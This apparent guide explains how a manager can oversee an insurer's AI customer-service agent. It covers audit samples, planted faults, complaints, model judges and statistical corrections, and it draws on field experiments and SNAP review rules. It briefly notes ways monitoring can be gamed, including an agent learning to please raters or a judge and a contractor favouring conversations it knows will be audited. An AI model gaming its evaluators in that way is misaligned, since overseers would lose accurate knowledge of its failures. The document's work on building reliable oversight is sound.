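- Managers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
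- Nobody reviews work if they would benefit from its approval.
- Other people re-examine a selection of past decisions.

The paper presents an argument and doesn't test whether these measures help people oversee agents. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots. Some of the measures also have drawbacks. For example, tracking how quickly reviewers approve things could reveal fatigue, but it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can leave a case open for longer.

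Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better logs and explanations would help. They agree, but say these won't help someone who is too tired to read them. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' preferences can't produce them if users prefer confident answers to correct ones.

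An audit sample avoids part of this problem because the work is already finished, so the inspector can take as long as each case needs, and 400 conversations a month is manageable. But an audit two months later can't prevent a wrong payment or a false promise. Where a single mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, the insurer still needs somebody to approve the action beforehand, and the requests must be few enough that this person reads them.

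Planted errors can test an inspector just as they can test a model judge. Suppose the manager adds 40 altered conversations, each with one planted fault, to the 400 real ones, and the inspector catches 32 of the 40, or 80%. If the inspector also catches 80% of real failures, the 80 they found suggest that there were about 100, which would put the failure rate at 25% instead of 20%. Because 40 planted faults give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, the number of real failures could be anywhere from about 90 to 120, even before allowing for chance in which conversations were sampled. The planted faults also need to be as subtle as real ones, because an inspector who catches every absurd refund of £10,000 may still miss one that is £40 too high.

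## How indirect oversight compares with direct supervision

Inspecting 400 conversations takes the insurer about 33 hours a month, whereas complaints and staff reports arrive without anyone looking for them. A similar trade-off exists in politics. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued that the US Congress could control government agencies even though it seemed to make little effort to watch them, because it could rely on others to report problems.

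### Patrols and alarms

In a *police patrol*, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, to find violations and discourage new ones. With *fire alarms*, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, report violations and seek a remedy. *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021) gives the annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol, and the news in 2014 that veterans had died while waiting for care at government health facilities as an example of an alarm.

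One argument for alarms is that they cost Congress less, because the people who watch the agency do so at their own expense. Together, these people can also examine more decisions, in more depth, than Congress could. Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* adds that alarms direct legislators' attention to what their constituents care about. Likewise, a policyholder reads every conversation with the insurer's agent, which no inspection team could do.

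The main reply is that the quality of alarms depends on the people who raise them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) calls these people sentinels and compares some of them to students, who complain to a professor when a teaching assistant marks them too low but never when the mark is too high. Customers don't report undeserved refunds for the same reason. Sentinels with extreme views can also raise so many alarms that the principal stops listening. In the paper's analysis of elections, a challenger's accusations can inform voters well, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort.

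*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn, 1994) lists conditions under which a principal can believe an interested party: making the report takes effort or money, lying carries a penalty, or the person is known to want what the principal wants. Claims staff who will still be working with the manager next year have a reputation to protect, but a policyholder who wants a refund usually doesn't, so the manager needs to check the policyholder's complaint against the payment records.

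Congress also monitors agencies itself instead of relying only on alarms. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite a series of studies showing that its committees spend considerable resources on this monitoring, although often in response to an alarm.

The distinction between patrols and alarms differs from the one between direct supervision and indirect oversight. Complaints and staff reports are alarms, and an audit sample is a patrol. A manager also patrols by running simulated tests in place of checking the real service, or by having a model judge score every transcript in place of a human inspector.

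### An experiment on 608 village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested patrols and alarms in a randomised experiment on Indonesian road projects. A national programme gave each village a grant, typically about $8,800, more than the average village's annual budget. An elected village team bought the materials, hired workers and covered a dirt road with rock, sand and gravel. The team had to account for the money at three public meetings, but usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the village elite. Government auditors inspected about 4% of projects.

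Before construction began, Olken randomly assigned the villages to different kinds of oversight:

- **Audits.** Some villages learned that government auditors would definitely inspect their project. The auditors would check the accounts and the road, then read out their findings at a village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked public embarrassment and having to return the money.
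- **Invitations.** In some villages, schools or neighbourhood heads handed out hundreds of invitations to the public meetings.
- **Comment forms.** In others, each invitation came with an anonymous form. Villagers put their comments in a sealed box, and a researcher read out a summary at the meeting.

The audits were independent of the other two measures, which produced six groups of villages:

| | No invitations | Invitations | Invitations and comment forms |
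|---|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of an audit | 114 | 105 | 106 |
| Certain audit | 93 | 94 | 96 |

Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts, because officials might otherwise have worried that auditors visiting a neighbouring village would inspect theirs too.

He calculated how much money had gone missing by comparing what each village said it had spent with an independent estimate of what the road had cost. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in the finished road. They measured the rock, sand and gravel in each hole and used the road's length and width to calculate the total. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their pay. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the team built four test roads to measure the normal loss and allowed for it.

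*Missing spending* is the difference between the logarithms of the reported and estimated costs. If a village reported $8,000 for a road that the engineers valued at $6,300, its missing spending would be ln(8,000) − ln(6,300), or about 0.24. This means roughly 24% of the spending was unaccounted for, which was also the average across the study.

Audits reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Each audit cost about $500, but the average village had a net gain of $245. Audits had the largest effect where officials faced an election soon.

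Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Olken suggests this may be because the auditors mostly found procedural faults, not proof of a crime. Officials also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which was harder for an audit to detect.

The invitations brought more people to the meetings. J-PAL reports that the number of attendees from outside the elite rose from 16 to 29 per meeting. The comment forms produced hundreds of comments in each village. On average, though, neither measure reduced missing spending by a statistically significant amount.

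### Why villagers noticed missing wages

The invitations did reduce missing wages. Many villagers worked on the roads, so they knew what the team had paid them and stood to gain personally from challenging a false figure. But a villager who counted truckloads of gravel would do all the work and share the benefit of a better road with everyone else. Materials accounted for about three quarters of spending, so protecting wages had little effect on the total amount missing.

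Comment forms reduced missing spending only where schools distributed all of them. Elsewhere, village officials could give the forms mostly to their own supporters. A contractor running the insurer's chat service could similarly choose which policyholders receive a questionnaire.

Villagers also could not see much of the theft. *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) used a survey of 3,691 adults in 477 villages with these road projects. The villagers seemed able to detect inflated prices but not inflated quantities. Almost all the theft came from inflated quantities, and prices were on average close to their true level. Officials had apparently chosen the method that villagers were least likely to notice.

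Villagers' suspicions were only slightly informative. A 10% increase in missing spending was associated with an increase of only 0.8% in the probability that a villager suspected any corruption. Comparisons between villages could even mislead, because people in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption although less money was missing there. Olken suggests that distrust may have led them to watch the project more closely. An insurer that ranked its regional offices by customer trust could similarly place a well-run office below a worse one.

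### Audits can discourage people from reporting

Olken's averages for invitations and comment forms combine villages with and without a certain audit. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and separated them. They also combined the villages that received only invitations with those that received comment forms as well. Where schools handed out the invitations, missing spending was as follows:

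| | No invitations | Invitations through schools |
|---|---|---|
| 4% chance of an audit | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Certain audit | 19.2% | 20.1% |

Where an audit was not certain, inviting villagers through schools reduced missing spending by about 9 percentage points, nearly as much as an audit did. Where an audit was certain, these invitations made no clear difference. Invitations sent through neighbourhood heads had little effect in either case.

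Villagers also participated less in the meetings when they knew auditors were coming. People in villages without a guaranteed audit were about 5% more likely to attend and 27% more likely to raise a corruption-related problem. These villages were more than twice as likely to take serious action over a problem, such as replacing a supplier. Gonzalez and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that people saw less need to speak up when an auditor would check the project anyway.

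They estimate that participation without audits was almost three times as cost-effective as audits alone, and they found no sign that it led officials to hire more relatives. But the experiment had few villages for this kind of comparison, which they made years after the original study. They also note that the audits were equally thorough everywhere, so they can't tell from the data whether auditors would do better or worse work where villagers were more active.

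If an insurer introduces a monthly audit and its claims staff then report fewer errors, the agent may have improved, or the staff may be relying on the inspector to find the errors. The manager should tell staff how few conversations the audit covers. The effect might be weaker than in Indonesia, because the villagers knew that their own project would be audited, while the insurer inspects only 4% of conversations.

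### Deterrence and measurement

Direct supervision can deter bad work and measure how much of it there is. In Indonesia, the government auditors deterred theft, but their findings were mostly procedural, so Olken's engineers had to measure how much was missing.

Deterrence depends on how people react to the chance that someone will check their work. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment that varied the monitoring of call-centre employees. The experiment tested the economists' "rational cheater" model, in which employees shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction of the employees behaved as the model predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the changes in monitoring. An employer therefore can't assume that everyone who works well does so for fear of being checked, or that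 more checks will improve everyone's work.

Announcing an audit doesn't usually make an AI agent more careful, so Olken's reduction of 8 percentage points can't be used to estimate how much an audit would improve the insurer's agent. The manager can instead use the audit's findings to correct the agent. Deterrence still matters for the people around the agent, such as a contractor that reports its own failure rate or an employee who writes the agent's instructions.

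The two purposes also require different amounts of checking. Auditing 4% of the insurer's conversations is enough to measure a failure rate of 20% to within 4 percentage points. In Indonesia, more than a quarter of the money went missing when the chance of an audit was 4%. Each village had only one road project, so its officials had a 96% chance of not being audited.

If a contractor handles thousands of conversations and mishandles 100 of them, the probability that a 4% sample misses all 100 is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or less than 2%. An employee who mishandles only one conversation a month will probably not be caught that month.

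The manager should therefore tell the contractor that audits take place, but not which conversations they will cover. If the contractor knew, it could take extra care with those conversations, and the audit would make the service look better than it is.

### Why two studies of medical notes cannot give a reporting rate

Nobody has run an experiment like Olken's on an AI agent. The closest evidence comes from two separate studies of note-writing tools. In one hospital system, clinicians commented on 0.93% of encounters, and an audit of three products found errors in 31.3% of notes. It is tempting to divide the first figure by the second and conclude that clinicians report about 3% of faulty notes. That would be wrong for several reasons:

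- **The products differ.** The hospital study covered one company's tool, and the audit wasn't a test of that tool in that hospital.
- **The cases differ.** The clinicians were treating real patients, while the audit used acted, simulated and scripted consultations.
- **A comment is not a count of errors.** Some comments praised the tool, and one comment can describe several errors.
- **The standard differs.** Clinicians commented on whatever they thought worth mentioning, while the audit applied a strict definition of an error.

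The true reporting rate could be well above or below 3%. To find it, researchers would have to apply both methods to the same notes. The hospital would keep each original draft and a recording of the consultation, with the patient's consent, and clinicians would comment as usual. Inspectors would then check every note with a comment and a random sample of the others, without knowing which notes had comments.

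Suppose clinicians commented on 500 of 50,000 notes, and the inspectors found the following:

| | All notes | Notes inspected | Inspected notes with an error | Estimated notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Without a comment | 49,500 | 1,000 | 200 | 9,900 |

Clinicians would then have commented on 400 of about 10,300 faulty notes, or 3.9%. Allowing for chance in the sample of 1,000, the figure could be from about 3.5% to 4.4%. A comment might be about something other than the error the inspectors found, so the inspectors should compare the two after giving their verdicts.

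The study should also record how serious each error was. If clinicians reported most of the dangerous errors and ignored the spelling mistakes, comments would be much more useful than one would expect from the 3.9% figure. Audits may also discourage reporting. To test this, the hospital could announce the audit in some randomly chosen departments and compare how often clinicians comment there and elsewhere.

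Amazon's test of model judges applied two methods to the same conversations, an informed judge and a conversation-only judge. Both were proxies, so the test doesn't show how either would compare with a human inspector.

### Strengths and weaknesses of each approach

For the insurer's agent, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Direct supervision | Indirect oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High for each case: about 33 hours to inspect 400 conversations | Low for each case, but the manager has to build tests, validate the judge and investigate reports |
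| Coverage | Usually a small sample, but a random one represents all conversations | A judge can score every conversation; complaints and ratings cover only people who respond |
| Rare failures | A sample of 400 has a 33% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations | Complaints can reveal them if somebody notices; tests can if the tester thought of them |
| Failures users cannot see | An inspector with the right records can find them | Complaints and ratings miss them; outcome checks and a judge with the records find some |
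| Privacy | An inspector reads what customers wrote, including any medical or financial details | Simulated tests can use invented customers; a model judge processes the same conversations as an inspector |
| Delay | None if someone approves each action beforehand; weeks or months if the audit waits for the outcome | Tests can come before release; complaints may take minutes or months |
| Ease of gaming | Difficult if the manager draws the cases in secret, though people may move misconduct to things the audit doesn't cover | Easier: an agent can learn to please raters or a judge, and an operator can discourage complaints |

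Direct supervision becomes much more expensive if the manager wants to prevent failures as well as count them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that effective human oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent. The manager may also intervene too late, after the agent has done something irreversible. The insurer can recover a mistaken payment more easily than it can help someone who cancelled another policy because the agent wrongly said they were covered.

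The table also assumes that inspectors work carefully. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts that developers take when reviewing an agent's work as a necessary response to limited time and complex systems. An insurer that asks one inspector to read 1,600 conversations a month instead of 400 may therefore get less reliable verdicts.

Complaints can reveal rare failures that users notice, and audits can reveal common failures that they don't, but both can miss a failure that is rare and goes unnoticed. Suppose the agent wrongly tells one policyholder in 5,000 that subsidence is covered. The policyholder has no reason to complain until their house is damaged, and a random sample of 400 conversations has only about an 8% chance of including such a case. The manager is more likely to find the error by testing the agent on subsidence questions or inspecting only the conversations that mention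 subsidence, but first has to suspect that the agent's answers on the subject might be wrong.

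## Combining the evidence into one estimate

An audit sample of 400 conversations gives the insurer an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A model judge reads all 10,000 conversations but gets some of them wrong. The manager can combine the two by using the sample to measure the judge's mistakes, then correcting the judge's failure count for the whole month.

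Suppose the judge flags 1,500 of the 10,000 conversations, or 15%, as failures. Inspectors read 400 at random, and their verdicts compare with the judge's like this:

| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 44 | 36 | 80 |
| Succeeded | 16 | 304 | 320 |
| All | 60 | 340 | 400 |

The judge missed 36 failures and wrongly flagged 16 successes. These mistakes partly cancel out, but the judge still found a failure rate of only 15%, while the inspectors found 20%. At these rates, about 1,100 of the month's 1,500 flagged conversations really failed, and so did about 900 of the 8,500 that the judge passed.

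### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate, and worked out how to adjust it. For the insurer, the correction uses four quantities:

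- *p* is the share of all conversations that the judge flags (0.15).
- *Se*, the judge's *sensitivity*, is the share of failures that it flags (44/80 = 0.55).
- *Sp*, the judge's *specificity*, is the share of successes that it passes (304/320 = 0.95).
- *θ* is the true failure rate, which the manager wants to know.

The judge's flags are made up of the failures it catches and the successes it flags by mistake, so

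*p* = *θ* × *Se* + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − *Sp*).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) = (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.55 + 0.95 − 1) = 20%.

This judge would flag 5% of conversations even if none had failed, and each extra percentage point of real failures raises its flag rate by only half a point. The manager therefore subtracts 5 points from the 15% flag rate and doubles the result, which gives an estimated failure rate of 20%.

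The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and successes equally often. The smaller *J* is, the more the correction magnifies errors in the other numbers. If the judge had flagged only 4% of conversations, the formula would give an impossible failure rate of −2%, a sign that the error rates don't fit the conversations.

The error rates are themselves estimates, and their uncertainty can matter more than the correction. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the example of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but its *standard error* (the typical size of the error due to chance, about half the margin of error) is 3.7 percentage points. The true rate could therefore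 be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which an earlier study measured on only 32 people without HIV.

For the insurer, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 for the sample alone. The correction uses the sample only to estimate the judge's error rates, and does not use the sample's own failure rate of 80 in 400 random conversations. This disadvantage is common. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Even under idealised conditions, in only 6 of 56 pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images, did measuring the judge's error rates take fewer human labels than checking random answers.

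### Prediction-powered estimation

A more efficient method starts with the judge's rate and adds its average error in the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, and note that survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the *difference estimator*. If *y* is the share of the sample that failed and *x* is the share of the sample that the judge flagged, then

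*θ* = *p* + (*y* − *x*) = 0.15 + (0.20 − 0.15) = 20%.

A mediocre judge deserves less influence than this formula gives it. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a weight, here called *w*:

*θ* = *y* + *w* × (*p* − *x*).

The weight *w* determines how much the judge's flags correct for an unrepresentative sample. With *w* = 0, the estimate depends only on the sample, and with *w* = 1 it is the same as before. Suppose the inspectors had found failures in 22% of the sample, and the judge had flagged 18% of the sample but only 15% of the whole month. The failure rate would then probably be higher in the sample than in the whole month, so a weight of 0.6 would lower the estimate to 22% + 0.6 × (15% − 18%), or about 20%.

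The best weight depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the inspectors' verdicts. In the original sample, 11% of the conversations both failed and drew a flag, so the best weight is

*w* = (0.11 − *y* × *x*) / [*x* × (1 − *x*)] = (0.11 − 0.03) / 0.1275 ≈ 0.6.

The judge flagged 15% of both the sample and the month, so every weight gives an estimate of 20%, and only the precision changes:

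| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 15% | 0.4 points | 14.3% to 15.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 20% | 3.0 points | 14.0% to 26.0% |
| Sample alone | 20% | 2.0 points | 16.1% to 23.9% |
| Sample plus judge at full weight | 20% | 1.8 points | 16.4% to 23.6% |
| Sample plus judge at the best weight | 20% | 1.7 points | 16.7% to 23.3% |

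The uncorrected flags give the narrowest range, but it is far from the true rate. At full weight, the precision of the combined estimate depends on how much the judge's error varies. If a missed failure counts as 1, a false flag as −1 and a correct verdict as 0, the variance is 52/400 − 0.05² = 0.1275, so the standard error is √(0.1275/400), or about 1.8 percentage points. The judge's rate for the whole month adds almost no uncertainty because it covers so many conversations.

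*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the full-weight version is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. It also shows that when the judge answers only yes or no, no method can improve on the best-weighted version without further information or assumptions.

All of this requires that:

- the inspectors draw the 400 at random from the same 10,000 that the judge scored;
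- the agent, the judge and the judge's instructions stay the same throughout;
- nobody has used these 400 conversations to improve the judge, which would make its errors look smaller than they are elsewhere;
- the inspectors' verdicts are right.

### How much reading the judge saves

Without the judge, inspectors would have to read about 570 conversations to reach a standard error of 1.7 points. The judge therefore saves them about 170 conversations, or 14 hours of reading. The insurer could instead use the judge to keep the standard error at 2.0 points while reading 280 conversations rather than 400.

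Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give a rule of thumb for comparing translation systems that also works here. The share of human reading saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. The insurer's correlation is 0.56, so the judge saves about 31%. The saving depends on both kinds of error, as these judges show for a pool in which 20% of conversations fail:

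| Failures flagged | Successes flagged | What 400 readings are worth with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 570 readings |
| 80% | 47% | 430 readings |
| 80% | 2% | 1,120 readings |

The second row uses the error rates of the informed judge in Amazon's GAUGE audit. A judge with those rates catches more failures than the insurer's judge but raises so many false alarms that it saves very little reading. The manager might still prefer it for finding individual failures, if staff had time to check the flags.

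### Using last month's error rates

The Rogan-Gladen correction is most useful when the manager has no new sample. Suppose the judge flags 20% of the next month's conversations and inspectors haven't read any of them. Adding last month's average error of 5 points gives 25%, while the correction gives (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.50, or 30%. If the judge still catches 55% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successes, the 30% estimate is correct. With more failures, the judge also misses more, so its average error is no longer 5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction for this reason.

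An update to the agent can change which failures occur as well as how many. Suppose half of last month's failures were obvious and half were subtle, and the judge caught 80% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. An update then removes all the obvious failures, and the true failure rate falls from 20% to 10%. The judge now flags 7.5% of conversations, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, still using the 55% catch rate, gives a failure rate of 5%. The manager would believe that failures had fallen by three quarters when they had only halved.

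*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) reports a partly artificial test in which the scores of four agents were all corrected with the same pair of error rates. The corrected scores were off by up to 24.5 percentage points on average, and none of the 250 repetitions ranked all four agents correctly. With an added random audit of each agent's own work, the average error was below 0.3 points. The paper also cites an analysis of agents that use websites, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that merely takes more steps could therefore seem to have got worse.

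Using the same error rates for both agents can also reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions. One was 4.8 points more accurate, but a shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% range entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge was barely better than guessing on the stronger model's answers (*J* = 0.09) but did better on the other's (*J* = 0.38). Before choosing between two agents, the manager should measure *J* for each. If the values clearly differ, each agent needs its own sample.

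### Error rates from the wrong conversations

Conversations with complaints are convenient to use because staff have already investigated them, but they can give misleading estimates. Suppose the manager takes 400 of these, of which 160 failed. The judge flagged 120 of the failures, or 75%, because people tend to complain about obvious mistakes, and it wrongly flagged 5% of the successes, as before. The true failure rate for the month is 20%, but the rate in the complaint sample is 40%, and applying the judge's error rates from that sample to the month's flags gives (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.70, or 14%.

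Reading only the conversations that the judge flagged would be no better, because they include none of the failures it missed. This sample can also make the judge look worse than it is. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a judge in a system that turns questions into database queries. The judge's agreement with people was about what chance would produce on 234 cases it had flagged (a kappa of 0.04), but higher on 200 random cases (a kappa of 0.42).

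The manager can read extra flagged conversations as long as the estimate weights each group by its true size. But splitting the 400 evenly between flagged and unflagged conversations would raise the standard error from 1.7 to 1.9 points, because most conversations are unflagged. Choi and colleagues saw a larger loss of precision when they grouped answers by how confident a model said it was. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.6 points when they read equal numbers from each group and 2.5 points when they read in proportion to group size.

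A judge tested on one kind of task may also make different mistakes on another. Suppose the judge flags 15% of conversations about refunds and 15% of those about cover, but the true failure rates are 10% and 30%. If the two topics are equally common, adding 5 points gives the right overall rate but the wrong rate for each topic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that combined results can hide such opposite errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a simple correction worked well for retail calls, but that corrections depended on the type of service and were unreliable for qualities on which human raters disagreed. GAUGE's adjustment for customers' personalities also failed on a personality missing from its data.

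### When the inspectors are wrong

If inspectors missed a fifth of the failures, they would report a failure rate of 20% when the true rate is 25%. Adding the judge would only narrow the range around the wrong figure. The manager can treat the inspectors' results as another imperfect measure and have a senior colleague check some of their work.

The US food-aid programme SNAP does this with the states that run it. Under eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, state officials review a sample of cases and a federal agency reviews some of them again. The agency then adjusts the state's result with the formula used above, *y* + *w* × (*p* − *x*). Here *y* is the federal result for the cases both reviewed, *x* is the state's result for the same cases, and *p* is the state's result for its full sample.

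Suppose a senior claims handler rereads 80 of the insurer's 400 conversations, chosen at random. The inspectors had found 15 failures in those 80 (18.75%), and the senior handler finds 19 (23.75%), including 14 of the inspectors' 15. The inspectors' failure rate across all 400 was 20%, and the best weight is about 0.86, so the adjusted failure rate is 23.75% + 0.86 × (20% − 18.75%), or about 25%. With only 80 rereadings, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is wider than before, but the old margin didn't account for the inspectors' mistakes.

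SNAP also discourages states from leaving cases unreviewed. If a state completes only 90% of its required sample, the federal agency raises both the state's overpayment rate and its underpayment rate by a fifth of a standard error. An insurer could put a similar clause in its contract with a firm that audits its own service.

### What complaints and staff reports are for

Complaints and staff reports show that a type of failure exists and where to look for it, while a random sample shows how common it is. Similarly, the SNAP rules count complaints as evidence of how well a state runs the programme, but the state's official error rate comes from sampled reviews.

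Suppose three staff members report that the agent tells tenants they aren't covered for leaks from the flat above, when they are. A search finds 400 conversations about such leaks that month. An inspector reads a random 150 and finds the wrong answer in 60, or 40%, so the agent probably misinformed about 160 tenants. The monthly audit would contain only about six of these cases, which an inspector might not recognise as a pattern.

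The manager shouldn't add these 60 failures to the 80 from the audit. That would give 140 failures in 550 conversations, or 25%, which is too high even though each verdict was right, because the inspector had deliberately looked for failures.

Complaints can still help with the overall estimate in two ways. If investigators uphold 50 complaints about different conversations, at least 50 conversations failed. The manager also knows whether each conversation led to a complaint or a handover, so a statistician could combine these facts with the judge's flag to predict failure better. The statistician would then use the random sample to determine how much weight to give the prediction. An average star rating can't replace the sample because of non-response bias.

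### A monthly routine

Each month, the insurer samples 400 conversations from two months earlier, so that most of their outcomes are known. The judge scores every conversation from that earlier month. If the agent changed during the month, the insurer needs separate samples from before and after the change.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Inspectors read the 400 random conversations | 33 |
| They also read 40 altered conversations with planted faults, mixed in with the rest | 3 |
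| A second person rereads 100 of the 400 without seeing the first verdicts | 8 |
| An inspector reads 150 conversations on subjects raised by complaints or staff | 13 |
| The team settles disagreements, calculates the estimates and writes the report | 4 |
| Total | 61 |

This is about 7% of the 833 hours it would take to read everything. The manager then receives a single page with:

- the estimated failure rate, its range and the method used, such as "20% (16.7% to 23.3%), from 400 conversations read and 10,000 judged";
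- the same for failures that could have cost a policyholder money or cover, such as 16 of the 400, or 4% (2.5% to 6.4%);
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and its *J* of 0.50 (0.39 to 0.61), which Fiedler recommends reporting with every corrected result;
- the share of planted faults that the inspectors caught, and how often the two readers agreed;
- failures that complaints or staff brought to light, with an estimate of how common each one is;
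- any changes to the agent, the judge or the policy wording.

The page also includes a provisional Rogan-Gladen estimate for the latest month, because the audited conversations are two months old.

The manager should set limits before seeing any results, for example 15% for all failures and 2% for serious ones. SNAP's rule for penalising states is a useful model because it allows for bad luck. A state is liable only if there is a 95% statistical probability that its error rate was more than 5% above the national average, for at least the second year in a row. The insurer could use a similar rule:

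| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole range for all failures is above 15% | Wider inspection: read another 400 conversations, mainly on the subjects with the most failures |
| This happens two months in a row | Restriction: staff take over the worst subjects until a new sample is within the limit |
| The whole range for serious failures is above 2% | Restriction at once, without waiting for a second month |
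| One confirmed failure causes serious harm | Staff take over that task the same day, and an inspector searches for similar cases |
| The provisional estimate for the latest month rises by half | Wider inspection of that month |
| Inspectors catch fewer than 70% of the planted faults | The manager treats the failure rate as a minimum and has a senior colleague reread part of the sample |
| Serious failures stay above 2% after a restriction, or nobody can find their cause | Withdrawal of the agent |

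In the worked example, both ranges are above their limits, so the manager would order a wider inspection and restrict the agent straight away.

If the true failure rate were exactly 15%, the whole range would fall above the limit by chance about once in 40 months, and very rarely two months in a row. If the true rate were 20%, one month's audit would reveal the problem about 85% of the time, compared with about 70% without the judge.

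These figures assume that inspectors read all 400 conversations before anyone looks at the result. Ameur and colleagues simulated auditors who recalculated an ordinary 95% range after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The range contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the simulations. A manager who keeps checking and stops as soon as the agent looks good enough will therefore approve too many bad agents. Some ranges remain valid however often someone checks them, but they are wider and assume that the agent doesn't change.
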